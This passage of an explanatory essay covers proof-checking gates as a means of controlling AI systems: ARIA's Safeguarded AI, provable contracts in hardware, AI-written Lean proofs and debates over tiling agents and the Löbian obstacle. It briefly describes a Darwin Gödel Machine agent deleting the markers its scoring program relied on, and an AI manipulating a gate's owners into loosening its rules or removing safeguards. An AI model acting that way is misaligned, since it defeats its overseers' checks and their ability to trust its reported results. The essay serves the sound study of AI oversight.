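The level falls by 1 to 4 a minute when it is above 55 and rises by 2 to 5 when it is below 45, so V shrinks by at least 1 every minute until the level is within 5 centimeters of 50. The same arithmetic shows that the level then stays in that range. A tank that starts at 80 reaches it within 25 minutes. The function V is the certificate, and anyone can check it by confirming that V shrinks as required, without simulating the tank.

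For systems with random behavior, a similar function can prove an upper limit on the probability of failure. Suppose a function is never negative, never rises on average from one step to the next, and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then no more than the function's starting value. If it starts at 0.001, the risk is at most one in a thousand. In his thesis, Dalrymple includes this type among the certificates he hopes to use, along with barrier certificates, which work like the tank's upper and lower limits.

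A function trained to behave correctly on millions of sample states may still fail at states between them. The checker therefore has to confirm the conditions for *every* state, usually by dividing the possible states into regions and calculating bounds for each. This takes more complex software than multiplying two factors, and all of that software belongs to the trusted base unless it produces a proof that a simpler program can check.

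### Proofs in hardware

A proof check is useful only if nobody can bypass it, so Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, wanted to build it into physical devices. A graphics processor would run only code that carries a proof of compliance, and a DNA synthesizer or a drone would not operate without one. They cite Necula's proof-carrying code as a foundation and expect AI to find proofs that are too complex for people.

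They use the term "provable contract" for a rule that secure hardware enforces in this way. A provable meta-contract controls how anyone may create or change other contracts, for example by requiring a vote. The hardware would erase its cryptographic keys if it detected tampering. It could also enforce simple limits on AI systems, such as an expiry date, a permitted location, or a supply of digital tokens that a regulator could cut off.

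Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate the idea with a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make it, and releases it from drones. Separate gates would block the design program, the processors, the synthesizer and the drones, so the group would have to defeat every gate. Some of these gates are much easier to specify than others. Keeping a drone out of certain areas requires a map and a reliable position sensor, whereas ensuring that a molecule is safe for humans requires a model of human biology.

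Unlike Dalrymple and colleagues, Tegmark and Omohundro care what kind of program finally runs. They think neural networks are too messy to verify, and would use them mainly to discover algorithms and knowledge. Other AI tools would turn what the networks learned into ordinary code with a proof attached. People would decide on the specification. AI could write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker. For the checker, they point to an existing 300-line program for the mathematical language Metamath.

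Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling a superintelligent AI. Gödel's completeness theorem, which is different from his incompleteness theorems, shows that any statement true in every model of some axioms has a proof from those axioms. They conclude that, because computers have finitely many states, any safety property without a proof can be violated, and a powerful enough AI may find a way to do so.

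This is true of a finite system with a complete description, since checking every state would count as a proof. But a program with only 100 bits of memory has about 10^30 states, so a proof can exist and still be too long to find or write down. So failing to find one doesn't show that the system is flawed. The violation may also exist only in the model. If the water tank's users never draw less than 2 centimeters a minute, adding 4 at a level of 78 is safe, but no proof exists because the model allows a draw of 1.

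### ARIA's gatekeeper

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) made this approach into a research program, Safeguarded AI, with David Dalrymple as its first director. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis describes a "gatekeeper", a process that uses advanced AI to build a safe system and lets that system operate only after a proof has passed a check. It has four stages:

1. AI models help experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, and help the people affected agree on a specification. People review every change.
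2. A training process adapts a powerful AI model into a controller that is easier to verify.
3. Another AI model searches for a proof that, for every starting condition in the model, the probability of an unsafe outcome stays below an agreed limit.
4. A proof checker, which has a formal proof of its own correctness, examines the result. If the proof is valid, the controller can go into use.

One sample specification requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed had it done nothing.

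Dalrymple would limit the AI models in the first stage to roughly human ability. People have to judge whether a world model is right, so they need help they can follow. The controller and the proof search could be far more capable, because a small program checks the proof.

The program planned to demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one area, such as balancing an electricity grid, managing supply chains or planning clinical trials. A larger aim was to persuade AI developers worldwide to use their most powerful systems only with such a gatekeeper. Dalrymple used a simple game with two developers to show why agreement mattered. Scores run from 0, for a catastrophic accident, to 1, for winning the race with unrestricted AI that turns out well.

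| | The other developer uses gatekeepers | The other developer doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| You use gatekeepers | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| You don't | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each developer scores higher by matching the other's choice, whether that is to use gatekeepers or to go without them. These scores depend on rough assumptions, including a 50 percent chance of an accident with unrestricted AI, which Dalrymple chose to represent minimal confidence either way. Another assumption is that developers would need gatekeepers for ten years and would meanwhile get about 17 percent of the economic benefit of unrestricted AI.

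### No mention of Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem and tiling agents appear nowhere in Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, in Tegmark and Omohundro's, or in either version of ARIA's thesis. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Vinge and Yudkowsky among those who have warned that advanced AI could threaten humanity. They also cite a 2015 paper by Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky on corrigibility, the design of AI systems that accept correction. Omohundro thanks Yudkowsky for discussions, and also Ramana Kumar, who worked with Fallenstein on reflection in HOL4.

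The omission matters little, because these designs don't require an AI system to approve a successor that reasons as it does. But a related question arises in proving that a whole system, including its gate, is safe. That proof needs the step "if the verifier approves an action, the action is safe". This step is easy to prove for the tank, since the verifier only adds and subtracts. If the verifier instead accepted any proof in a formal system T, the step would assume that what T proves about the tank is true, which T cannot in general prove. People can make the argument in a stronger system, and they have to do it only once if the verifier never changes.

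### The change of course

ARIA had planned to fund a large machine-learning effort at a single institution to train AI models for the gatekeeper's tasks. In November 2025 it canceled the selection shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have most of the necessary skills, so ARIA would do more good by building tools for them. Dalrymple adds that a proof checker gives AI models feedback that is hard to cheat, because a proof has to cover every case, not just the ones tested.

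ARIA then dropped a planned call for projects to apply the method to physical systems. ARIA explains on its program page, *Safeguarded AI*, that the call was part of an effort to show developers a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general chat service. The effort assumed that the most dangerous models might not become openly available, and ARIA concluded that this assumption had turned out to be false. Smaller projects already under way would continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains whose team had interviewed more than 80 professionals.

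Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program from the start, succeeded Dalrymple as director and wrote the May 2026 thesis. Under it, the tools receive the £18 million that had been set aside for machine learning, out of a total budget of £59 million. Ammann also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the plan is to make society more resilient instead. In terms of Dalrymple's game, this is a plan for a world in which other developers don't use gatekeepers.

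The first applications are now in cybersecurity, where attacks using AI make the need urgent and earlier work has shown that proofs can help. In a program at the US defense research agency DARPA, software with formal proofs, such as the seL4 operating system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board. Systems that combine a controller, a monitor and a backup remain in the thesis as a later possibility.

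Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, specifications and assumptions will make up most of what people must trust. Appel and colleagues had already found this in their proof-carrying system, where the safety specification accounted for most of the trusted lines. AI models will help write specifications too, and Ammann acknowledges the benefit will depend partly on how reliable and well aligned those models are. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter inviting applications, Ammann calls getting specifications right for real systems "genuinely hard".

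ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals dated May 20, invited some teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs and others to attack it. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists funding of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team of builders and a further deadline of October 31. Funded teams will work in eight-week sprints.

A large result came from outside the program in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its AI model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Necula had doubted that proving properties of programs already written would work at a realistic size, but Claude did this for existing libraries. The proofs cover chosen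 security properties of software, so they didn't need a model of a power grid or a patient. But they show that AI can now supply certificates in quantities that would once have taken experts years.

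## Machine-checked mathematics: accepting proofs from AI systems stronger than their readers

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results by an unreleased AI model. Some settled problems that specialists had worked on for decades. Almost nobody could follow the proofs when they appeared, so they became the largest test so far of whether people can rely on a result by checking it, without understanding how its author found it.

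OpenAI explains in its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, that many of the proofs come with versions in Lean, the proof language that the Airlock also uses. In *Lean*, Subramanian (2026) describes the language's design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. Here the AI model is the prover, and the kernel checks its proofs.

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and released results on 372. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean certificate. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. None of the withdrawn proofs had a Lean version, and all three failed because of a sign error, the kind of mistake a proof checker catches.

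### The Unique Games Conjecture

A unique game is a puzzle in which each variable takes a value from a fixed list. Each rule links two variables, and the value of either one determines what the other must be. Suppose the values are 0, 1 and 2, counted in a circle so that 2 + 1 = 0, and the rules are:

*y* = *x* + 1, *z* = *y* + 1, *x* = *z* + 2.

Following all three rules adds 4, which is the same as adding 1, so we never return to the starting value of *x*. No assignment satisfies every rule, but *x* = 0, *y* = 1, *z* = 2 satisfies the first two.

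When an assignment exists that satisfies every rule, finding one is easy. We guess a value for one variable, use the rules to work out the others, and try another guess if the values conflict. This method fails if even a few rules must be violated, because we don't know which ones. The computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that it is then extremely hard even to distinguish games where nearly all the rules can be satisfied from games where almost none can.

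*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) gives the theorem that OpenAI's model proved. For any fixed ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, a fast procedure turns every 3SAT formula into a unique game with these properties:

- If the formula has a solution, some assignment satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the rules.
- If it has none, no assignment satisfies more than a fraction δ.

3SAT is the problem of making a logical formula true when each of its clauses involves three variables. A fast method for 3SAT would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most experts believe that no fast method for 3SAT exists. When ε and δ are both 0.01, the theorem implies that a fast program for distinguishing games where 99 percent of the rules can hold from games where at most 1 percent can would also give a fast method for 3SAT, so such a program is just as unlikely to exist.

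The model also proved some of the conjecture's main consequences directly. One concerns choosing as few points as possible in a network so that every link touches a chosen point. An easy method is to pick any link that no chosen point touches, choose both its ends, and repeat. This method never uses more than twice the minimum number of points. The new proof shows that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is as hard as 3SAT.

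*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026), published the day after the release, reported that the Unique Games proof had a Lean certificate and that humans apparently understood almost none of the released proofs yet. The certificate spares readers from checking the proof's steps, but they still have to confirm that the formal statement is Khot's conjecture. For instance, the statement has to define "fast" for the procedure that turns a formula into a game. Without a time limit, the theorem would be trivial, because the procedure could solve the formula and then output one of two ready-made games. On October 10, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the release's formal statements matched the original problems.

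Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward the conjecture for years, read the paper on the night of the release. In messages that her husband, Aaronson, published, she called its central construction "alien craziness" and the writing impossible to follow without AI help. She asked Astra, an OpenAI model, what one component was supposed to achieve, and it pieced together an answer from claims scattered over the paper. She still thought a proof with a more natural construction might exist.

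Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that on September 11 people began messaging Dor Minzer, a leading expert on the conjecture, about a rumored AI proof and advising him to publish anything he had. Three computer scientists rushed to release a milestone result of their own before the AI proof came out.

Mathematicians had accepted a proof in this way before. Peter Scholze had "some small lingering doubts" about a difficult proof of his own, and a team led by Johan Commelin checked it in Lean. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, and made only minor corrections. In that case, though, Scholze could explain what he had meant.

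### The invariant subspace problem

Anthropic published a counterexample in December that is much easier to state and check. It too came from an unreleased model, a version of Claude. It concerns ℓ², the space of infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes add up to a finite total. A linear operator turns each list into another while respecting addition and scaling. It is bounded if it never increases that total by more than some fixed factor. For example, the shift operator turns (*a*, *b*, *c*, …) into (0, *a*, *b*, …).

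The lists that begin with 0 form an invariant subspace, because adding them, scaling them or applying the shift always produces another list that begins with 0. This subspace is also closed, which means that if a sequence of its members approaches a limit, the limit belongs to it too.

The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded operator on a space like ℓ² has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero vector alone and the whole space. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read found operators with no such subspace on Banach spaces, a broader class in which vectors have lengths but not necessarily angles between them. The question stayed open for Hilbert spaces such as ℓ², which have both. Claude constructed an operator on ℓ² with no such subspace, so the answer is no.

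The website Go Check Yourself examined the formal version in *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026). Anthropic's Lean files come to only 3,753 lines, but the proof draws on 55,855 definitions, theorems and other items, including those from Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib. It uses three axioms, all standard in Lean. Three checking programs, one written in C++, one in Rust and one in Lean, accepted it. Using independently written checkers guards against a mistake in any one of them, because a false proof would have to get past all three. Running a single checker on several machines would not guard against a mistake in that checker.

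The auditors also traced each term in the formal statement back to its definition and confirmed that the theorem is about Hilbert spaces and closed subspaces. When they deleted the condition "closed", the proof no longer passed, as it should, because the claim is false without that condition. For any nonzero list *v* and any operator T, T maps the collection of all finite combinations of *v*, T*v*, TT*v* and so on into itself, and this collection is always too small to fill ℓ².

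Two preprints from 2023, by Enflo and by Charles Neville, claim to prove the opposite of Anthropic's theorem. Anyone who accepts the formal statement and the checkers can conclude that both preprints contain a mistake, without having to find it. People who also want to understand the new operator can read a step-by-step account that the mathematician Cătălin Badea published within days.

### Reading a Lean file

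OpenAI's release is less uniform. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reports that 290 of OpenAI's theorems have Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code covered the paper's main theorem, but a reader who saw only that the paper "has Lean code" could easily assume it did.

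Some formal statements are long. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases, and considered the proof by far the best evidence that the theorem is stated correctly. If a definition had described the wrong group, the classification would probably have been false, and so impossible to prove. This reasoning doesn't help when a mistake makes a theorem easier to prove, as a missing time limit would in the Unique Games theorem.

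Running the check can also require a powerful computer. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the same blogger tried to compile it in a sandbox, in case the AI-written code did something harmful, and ran out of memory. The check succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which Anthropic provided. The kernel can also have bugs, and Lean's developers had to fix one that affected its soundness in 2026.

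### A weak verifier against every prover

A formal proof is a single message from the prover to the checker. Complexity theorists also study interactive proofs, in which the checker, usually called the verifier, can send the prover questions.

Suppose a prover claims that two networks of 50 numbered points are different, meaning that no renumbering of one gives the other. The verifier can't try all of the roughly 3 × 10^64 renumberings, so it picks one of the networks by coin toss, renumbers its points at random, and asks the prover which network it started from. If the networks are different, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same apart from numbering, the renumbered network doesn't reveal which one the verifier picked, and any prover will be right half the time. The chance that a prover making a false claim answers correctly in all of 20 rounds is 1 in 2^20, or about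 one in a million.

No amount of intelligence improves those odds, provided the prover can't see the coin. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, use the standard definition, which requires two properties of a verifier V:

- **Completeness.** Some honest prover can always convince V of the right answer.
- **Soundness.** For every prover P, every question *x* and every wrong answer *y*, the probability that P convinces V to accept *y* is at most *s*.

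The number *s* is the soundness error, about one in a million in the network example. The prover may have unlimited computing power and know V's code. Checking a Lean proof is the special case in which V asks no questions, and its soundness error is zero if the kernel is correct.

*State of the Art Report* (2023) cites Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it takes astronomically long. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A prover that played Hex perfectly could convince a verifier that the position was winning, even if the verifier had no idea how to play from there.

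The report also describes a weaker kind of system, called an argument, which is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Gabbay's succinct proofs are arguments in this sense. Anyone who uses one to check a highly capable AI has to estimate what that AI can compute, whereas an interactive proof requires no such estimate.

Both kinds assume a verifier that carries out every check exactly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies the case where the verifier is a person who may make mistakes while reviewing a model's answer. People who compare a Lean statement with the original conjecture may also make mistakes.

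A sound verifier accepts only valid proofs, but a rejected or missing proof leaves open whether the statement is provable. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, describe AI mathematics as a loop between a statistical proposer, which suggests candidate proofs, and a deductive verifier, which accepts or rejects each one. When the loop finds a proof, the answer "yes, this is provable" is correct however the proposer found it. If the loop stops after a set number of candidates and answers "no", it will be wrong about infinitely many provable statements. If it were wrong about only finitely many, we could add those to the program as a list of exceptions, and it would then decide correctly for every statement whether a proof exists. Alan Turing's 1936 work rules out any such program for a system as strong as arithmetic.

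A better proposer finds more proofs within the same limit, but its failure to find one still doesn't reliably show that none exists. OpenAI's model produced publishable results on fewer than a tenth of its 4,000 problems, which doesn't prove that the others are unsolvable.

### Models that prove their own answers

Amit and colleagues begin with a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90 percent on algebra tests, but that is an average over many questions, so he still doesn't know whether to believe this answer.

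"Models That Prove Their Own Correctness" proposes training a model to answer a question and then prove to a fixed, human-written verifier that the answer is correct. A model is β-self-proving if the verifier accepts its answer with probability at least β on questions drawn from a given distribution. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most *s*, however the model tries to convince it, then a β-self-proving model answers correctly with probability at least β − *s*. For example, if β is 0.9 and *s* is 0.001, that probability is at least 0.899.

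The verifier gives Bob the more useful guarantee. Its soundness holds for every question, including unusual ones that never appeared in the model's training, and would still hold if someone secretly replaced the model with a dishonest one.

Amit and colleagues give two training methods. In transcript learning, the model learns to imitate recorded conversations in which the verifier accepted. Developers can produce these records by running an honest prover, or sometimes by choosing a solution first and then constructing a problem that it solves. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model produces its own answers and proofs, and training reinforces only the attempts that the verifier accepts. A model that never succeeds would learn nothing this way, so developers can start with transcript learning and then switch to reinforcement learning.

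They proved that transcript learning works under simplifying assumptions, including one about the shape of the training problem that real neural networks generally don't satisfy. A variant of the second method, called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, has since become widely used. The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 under a new title, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*.

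Their experiment used a small arithmetic task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 1,071 and 462 the answer is 21, and a model can prove it by supplying the numbers −3 and 7:

−3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = −3,213 + 3,234 = 21.

The verifier checks this sum and confirms that 21 divides both numbers. Anything that divides both must also divide the sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 21. A model that answered 7 instead could not supply the two whole numbers needed to make the sum equal 7, because the sum is always a multiple of 21.

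*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* reports that the best version, which learned from transcripts that also included intermediate steps of the calculation, proved its answer in 96 percent of cases. In the other 4 percent, the user learns only that this answer has no accepted proof, and can ask again or use another model.

### From theorems to programs

Programmers can use the same division of labor when an AI system writes software. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) tested whether language models could write a program from a formal specification, along with a proof that the program meets it. The paper calls this vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding" from an informal description. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages.

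| Language | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus (for Rust programs) | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

The tasks differ between languages, so the rates are only roughly comparable. In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver does much of the proof, while a model working in Lean has to supply more of it. Adding a description in ordinary English made no significant difference. On a simpler Dafny task, in which only the verification is missing, the best success rate had risen from 68 to 96 percent in about a year.

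Models soon moved on from benchmark exercises. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, reports in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving translated zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean and proved the new code correct for every input. De Moura adds that people had not expected this to be possible yet. Claude's proofs about 123 existing libraries followed in October.

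Compression is a convenient case because its main requirement fits in one sentence: decompressing a compressed file must give back the original. Famous mathematical problems are even more convenient because their statements are usually short, and mathematicians published and debated them long before any AI system began looking for a proof. If a prover substitutes an easier problem, others can therefore find the difference. Most software has no such statement until somebody writes one, and if the same AI system writes both the program and its specification, there may be nothing independent to compare the specification with.

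Checking a mathematical proof also requires no world model. Kang and Kim point out that axioms and definitions alone settle whether a text is a proof. Nobody had to measure anything to confirm Claude's counterexample. When a conclusion depends on data, a machine can check that the conclusion follows from the data, but that check doesn't show whether the data describe the world correctly.

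## Does it matter whether the checker is inside or outside the agent?

An AI model that sends a proof to Lean has no control over Lean's kernel. A tiling agent uses its own logic to judge its successor, and it can build a successor that uses a different logic. The table compares the cases so far.

| Case | Who proves | Who checks | What the proof establishes | Who trusts the checker, and on what grounds | Who may replace the checker |
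|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-carrying code | The producer of the code | The host's kernel | The program obeys the host's rules | The host's owner, who can read its five pages of code | The host's owner |
| Tiling agent | The parent | The parent, in its own formal system | Starting the successor leads to the goal or to a harmless default | The parent, which would need a proof that its own system is sound | The parent, by building a successor with a different rule |
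| Gödel machine | The machine's proof searcher | The same machine | A rewrite will raise the machine's expected utility | The designers, who assume that the axioms are consistent | The machine |
| Suggester-verifier agent | The suggester | A simple verifier in the same agent | An action is at least as good as the fallback | The designers, because the verifier is simple, and the agent itself when it approves a rewrite | The agent, through an approved rewrite |
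| Guaranteed safe AI | AI models and other tools | A verifier outside the AI system | An output meets the specification relative to the world model | The people responsible, who can read a short checker or rely on a proof that it is correct | The people responsible |
| Machine-checked mathematics | An AI model | Lean's kernel | A formal statement follows from the axioms | Readers, who can compare several independently written checkers | Lean's developers, though readers can also choose another checker |

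Who can change the checker (the last column) matters more than where it runs. A gate on the same computer as an AI system is still outside the system if only the gate's owners can change it, but even a gate on a distant computer is effectively inside the system if the system can install the gate's updates.

### The same assumption in a different place

Moving the checker outside the agent doesn't change the logic. The tiling agent's successor writes two numbers into memory registers only after proving, in the formal system T, that they meet its goal. An engineer could remove the proof check from the successor's code and run it on a separate computer that controls the registers. The parent's argument would stay the same. The parent would know that any pair reaching the registers has a proof in T, but it would still need to get from "T proves this" to "this is true". That step requires the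 soundness schema, which T cannot prove.

People who rely on an outside gate also assume that what the gate's proof system proves is true. Suppose a power company installs a gate that passes a controller's command only with a proof in T that the grid will stay stable. An engineer who goes home for the night is trusting both that every command has a proof in T and that what T proves about the grid is true. The forum post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues more generally that the problem, as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff state it, looks just as serious for a person building an AI system as for an agent reasoning about its own future behavior.

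The engineer has more freedom than the tiling agent, because nobody has programmed the engineer to act only on theorems of T. Mathematicians have worked in systems like T for about a century without finding a contradiction, and the engineer may consider that reason enough to believe T is sound. The engineer could also prove this in a stronger formal system. But an agent whose system is stronger than its successor's can do the same. The difficulty returns only if every generation needs a system as strong as the previous generation's.

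### A disagreement about where to start

In 2013, two researchers debated this question in the comments on a forum post, *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery*. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student who had worked on program verification, doubted that the Löbian obstacle would matter in practice. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe, but people regularly prove useful facts about complicated programs. An AI replacing its method of choosing actions could pick a replacement that was easy to reason about. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and list which groups the world might move to from each one under the new program. If no path through the list leads to a harmful group, the replacement is safe, and a simple program can confirm this.

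Steinhardt also suggested a more general rule, requiring a proof of safety with every proposed modification. The AI would miss some safe modifications that had no proof, but he didn't think this would restrict it much.

Benja Fallenstein replied that this was the obvious strategy and the one MIRI's work had started from. Fallenstein and Soares also built their 2014 model on it. Fallenstein thought the problem lay in the argument for believing that the strategy works, not in missing a few safe modifications. The argument is that the first program is safe until it changes itself, and it changes itself only with a proof that the new program is safe, so the new program will be safe.

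Fallenstein thought this was good reasoning. But Steinhardt had agreed that an AI could not approve a successor merely because the successor would act only on proofs, so he seemed willing to use an argument about the first AI that he would not let that AI use about its successor.

According to Fallenstein, the AI would need the same argument because nobody can examine a long line of successors one at a time. Suppose AI number 1 builds number 2, and so on up to number 1,000,000, whose design is far beyond number 1's understanding. People who approve number 1 want to conclude that number 1,000,000 will be safe because number 999,999 builds only safe successors, which is true because number 999,998 built only safe successors, and so on back to the start. Number 1 would have to reason this way too. Steinhardt's methods establish what a particular program does, but not that a later program will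 reason correctly about the programs it builds. For instance, they can show that a loop must end because a counter falls by one on each pass.

Steinhardt answered that people manage to reason about themselves and others without running into Löb's theorem. Fallenstein responded with a thought experiment in which a computer runs a detailed copy of Steinhardt's brain, and the copy tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes to itself while keeping its values. If careful human judgment let through one harmful change in a million, a billion changes would include about a thousand harmful ones. Fallenstein expected the copy either to end up with different values or to give up on most of the changes, and knew of no way to reach the necessary confidence except formal proof. Steinhardt thought there was probably a way of reasoning that was closer to how humans reason, safe enough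 for this purpose and not obstructed by Löb's theorem.

Steinhardt and Fallenstein didn't settle the matter. Steinhardt complained that the case for studying Löb's theorem was very abstract, and that the concrete examples he knew from AI and verification all counted against it. Fallenstein could not describe a real self-rewriting AI that ran into the obstacle, because nobody knew how to write one. In an earlier interview, MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), Fallenstein had said that a practical AI would be uncertain about many things and would not find proofs that its actions lead to good outcomes. Löb's theorem might still matter as one of a family of arguments that use self-reference to show what formal systems cannot do. MIRI similarly said in 2015 that it hoped work on formal proofs would lead to insights for more realistic approaches.

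Another participant thought it a bit unfair to dismiss undecidability as harmless in practice. For programs that search for proofs, a simple Gödel-style argument rules out the kind of guarantee people want, and the participant thought almost all other interesting forms of reasoning were even harder to prove things about. The participant also noted that nobody yet had a formal account of reasoning like "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality".

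Fallenstein was right that an AI runs into the obstacle if it has to vouch for its successors' reasoning, but Steinhardt was also right that it can make many useful changes without vouching for anyone's. How far an AI could get with those changes alone is still in dispute.

### What an outside gate changes

With an outside gate, people don't have to prove anything about the model that writes the proofs. Suppose a laboratory replaces the AI model behind its gate every month. Each new model may be much more capable than the last, but its outputs still need proofs in T, even after a thousand replacements. By contrast, a tiling agent that starts with the system T₇, and relies on having a stronger system than its successor, can rewrite itself only seven times.

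People still have to decide whether T and the checking program deserve trust, but they only have to decide once. They can read the checker, run a second one, or prove the first one correct in a stronger system. The laboratory gets no assurance about the models themselves. If it let a model act without the gate, it could infer very little from the accepted proofs about what the model would do.

An outside gate also keeps the agent from controlling the specification. A Gödel machine's proofs are about its own utility, even if that utility is a test score it can inflate. The travel agency's assistant, whose calls must pass the Airlock, may well prefer hotels that pay commission, but it has to prove that each booking follows the family's contract. The family may have agreed to a poor contract, but the assistant cannot change it.

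If the checker is outside the agent, other people can inspect the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this important for democratic oversight. In other safety-critical industries, a developer has to state the assumptions behind a safety claim, and regulators and the public can challenge them. Dalrymple and colleagues want the same for AI. They also expect certificates to help parties who distrust one another, and compare this to nuclear treaties. Countries ratified several of those treaties partly because each could verify that the others were not turning their nuclear activities to military use. Similarly, two rival companies could each run their own checker on the other's certificates. A tiling agent's confidence in its successor doesn't help a rival unless the agent publishes its proof, and a rival that checks the proof is acting as an outside checker.

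A company that relies on thorough testing has to repeat most of the tests for each new AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues think that once good specifications and verification tools exist, checking another system against them will cost much less, so developers will have less reason to cut corners. Dalrymple credits Eric Drexler's Open Agency Model with an earlier version of this division of labor, in which separate parts of a system specify the problem, solve it and check the solution.

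The prover's goals matter less behind a gate, but they still matter. Demski and colleagues define one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. By this definition, people can use an AI system behind a gate without trusting it, since they can accept its proofs while wishing it had different goals.

But the AI system may also want a different gate. Demski and colleagues warn that building safeguards into a highly capable AI system isn't enough, because the system must also have no motive to remove them, either by changing itself or by manipulating people. An outside gate can stop the system from removing safeguards by changing itself, but it does little about manipulation, because the system may be able to persuade the gate's owners to loosen its rules. In a separate description of his research plans, Demski argues for safeguards that an AI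 system would choose to keep, even if nobody intends to let it modify itself. If it would remove its safeguards given the chance, people are in effect fighting it and must never give it that chance.

### A fixed meta level

One reader of Demski's plans questioned whether research had to deal with the Löbian obstacle. The reader accepted that the obstacle matters for an AI that improves itself all the way to superintelligence, but thought that dealing with it makes the research considerably harder. For less ambitious purposes, the reader preferred to assume "some 'fixed meta level'" in the learning algorithm, meaning a part that governs how the rest of the system learns and changes. If this part stays fixed and is general enough, the AI can still become very powerful. Researchers might then find it easier to prove, or at least argue informally, that the AI will end up with good properties.

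An outside checker is a simple kind of fixed meta level. It controls only which of the AI's outputs take effect, not how the AI learns, so it is easier to describe completely.

Demski replied that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach, because results based on probability seemed strong enough and less suspicious. He also thought it better to prove safety properties of a whole system than to prove that each action meets some safety condition. But he was more pessimistic than the reader about powerful AI whose learned algorithm nobody understands. People cannot rule out that such an algorithm contains agents with their own opinions about self-improvement. If it does, a part of the system that its designers regard as fixed would stay fixed only if those agents could not reach it.

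A fixed part of the system can fail even without being changed. For example, one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents deleted the markers that its scoring program relied on. A proof-checking gate is less vulnerable to this if it computes what the proof must establish, as the kernel does in proof-carrying code, because it can then check everything the prover supplies.

### Four outputs at one gate

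Another participant in the 2013 discussion described an AI that controls a robotic arm inside a box. The box contains ingredients and tools for baking a cake, and a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan with more than a negligible chance of pressing the button. The cakes are poor, so someone lets the AI propose changes to its own code, subject to the same veto. The participant asked whether this AI would endanger the puppy, or would be safe but unable to improve itself in useful ways.

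The answer depends on what kind of output the AI submits. Suppose the arm slides along a rail marked in centimeters and can press the button only from beyond the 70 cm mark. Suppose also that the module is a gate that requires proofs in T. The table gives four outputs the AI might submit.

| Output | Example | What the proof must establish |
|---|---|---|
| A single action | Slide the arm from 20 to 40 | This movement will not press the button |
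| A program with a fixed invariant | A planner that never sends the arm beyond 60 | No movement it makes will press the button |
| A program that acts on whatever it proves | A planner that makes any movement it has proved safe in T | No movement it makes will press the button |
| A successor behind the same gate | Any planner whose every command must pass the gate | The planner cannot move the arm or change the gate except through the gate |

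In the single-action case, the arm stays between 20 and 40, so it never goes beyond 70. The gate receives the whole proof and checks each step. This doesn't require the soundness schema, because the gate accepts one statement with one proof, and accepting it implies nothing about T's other proofs.

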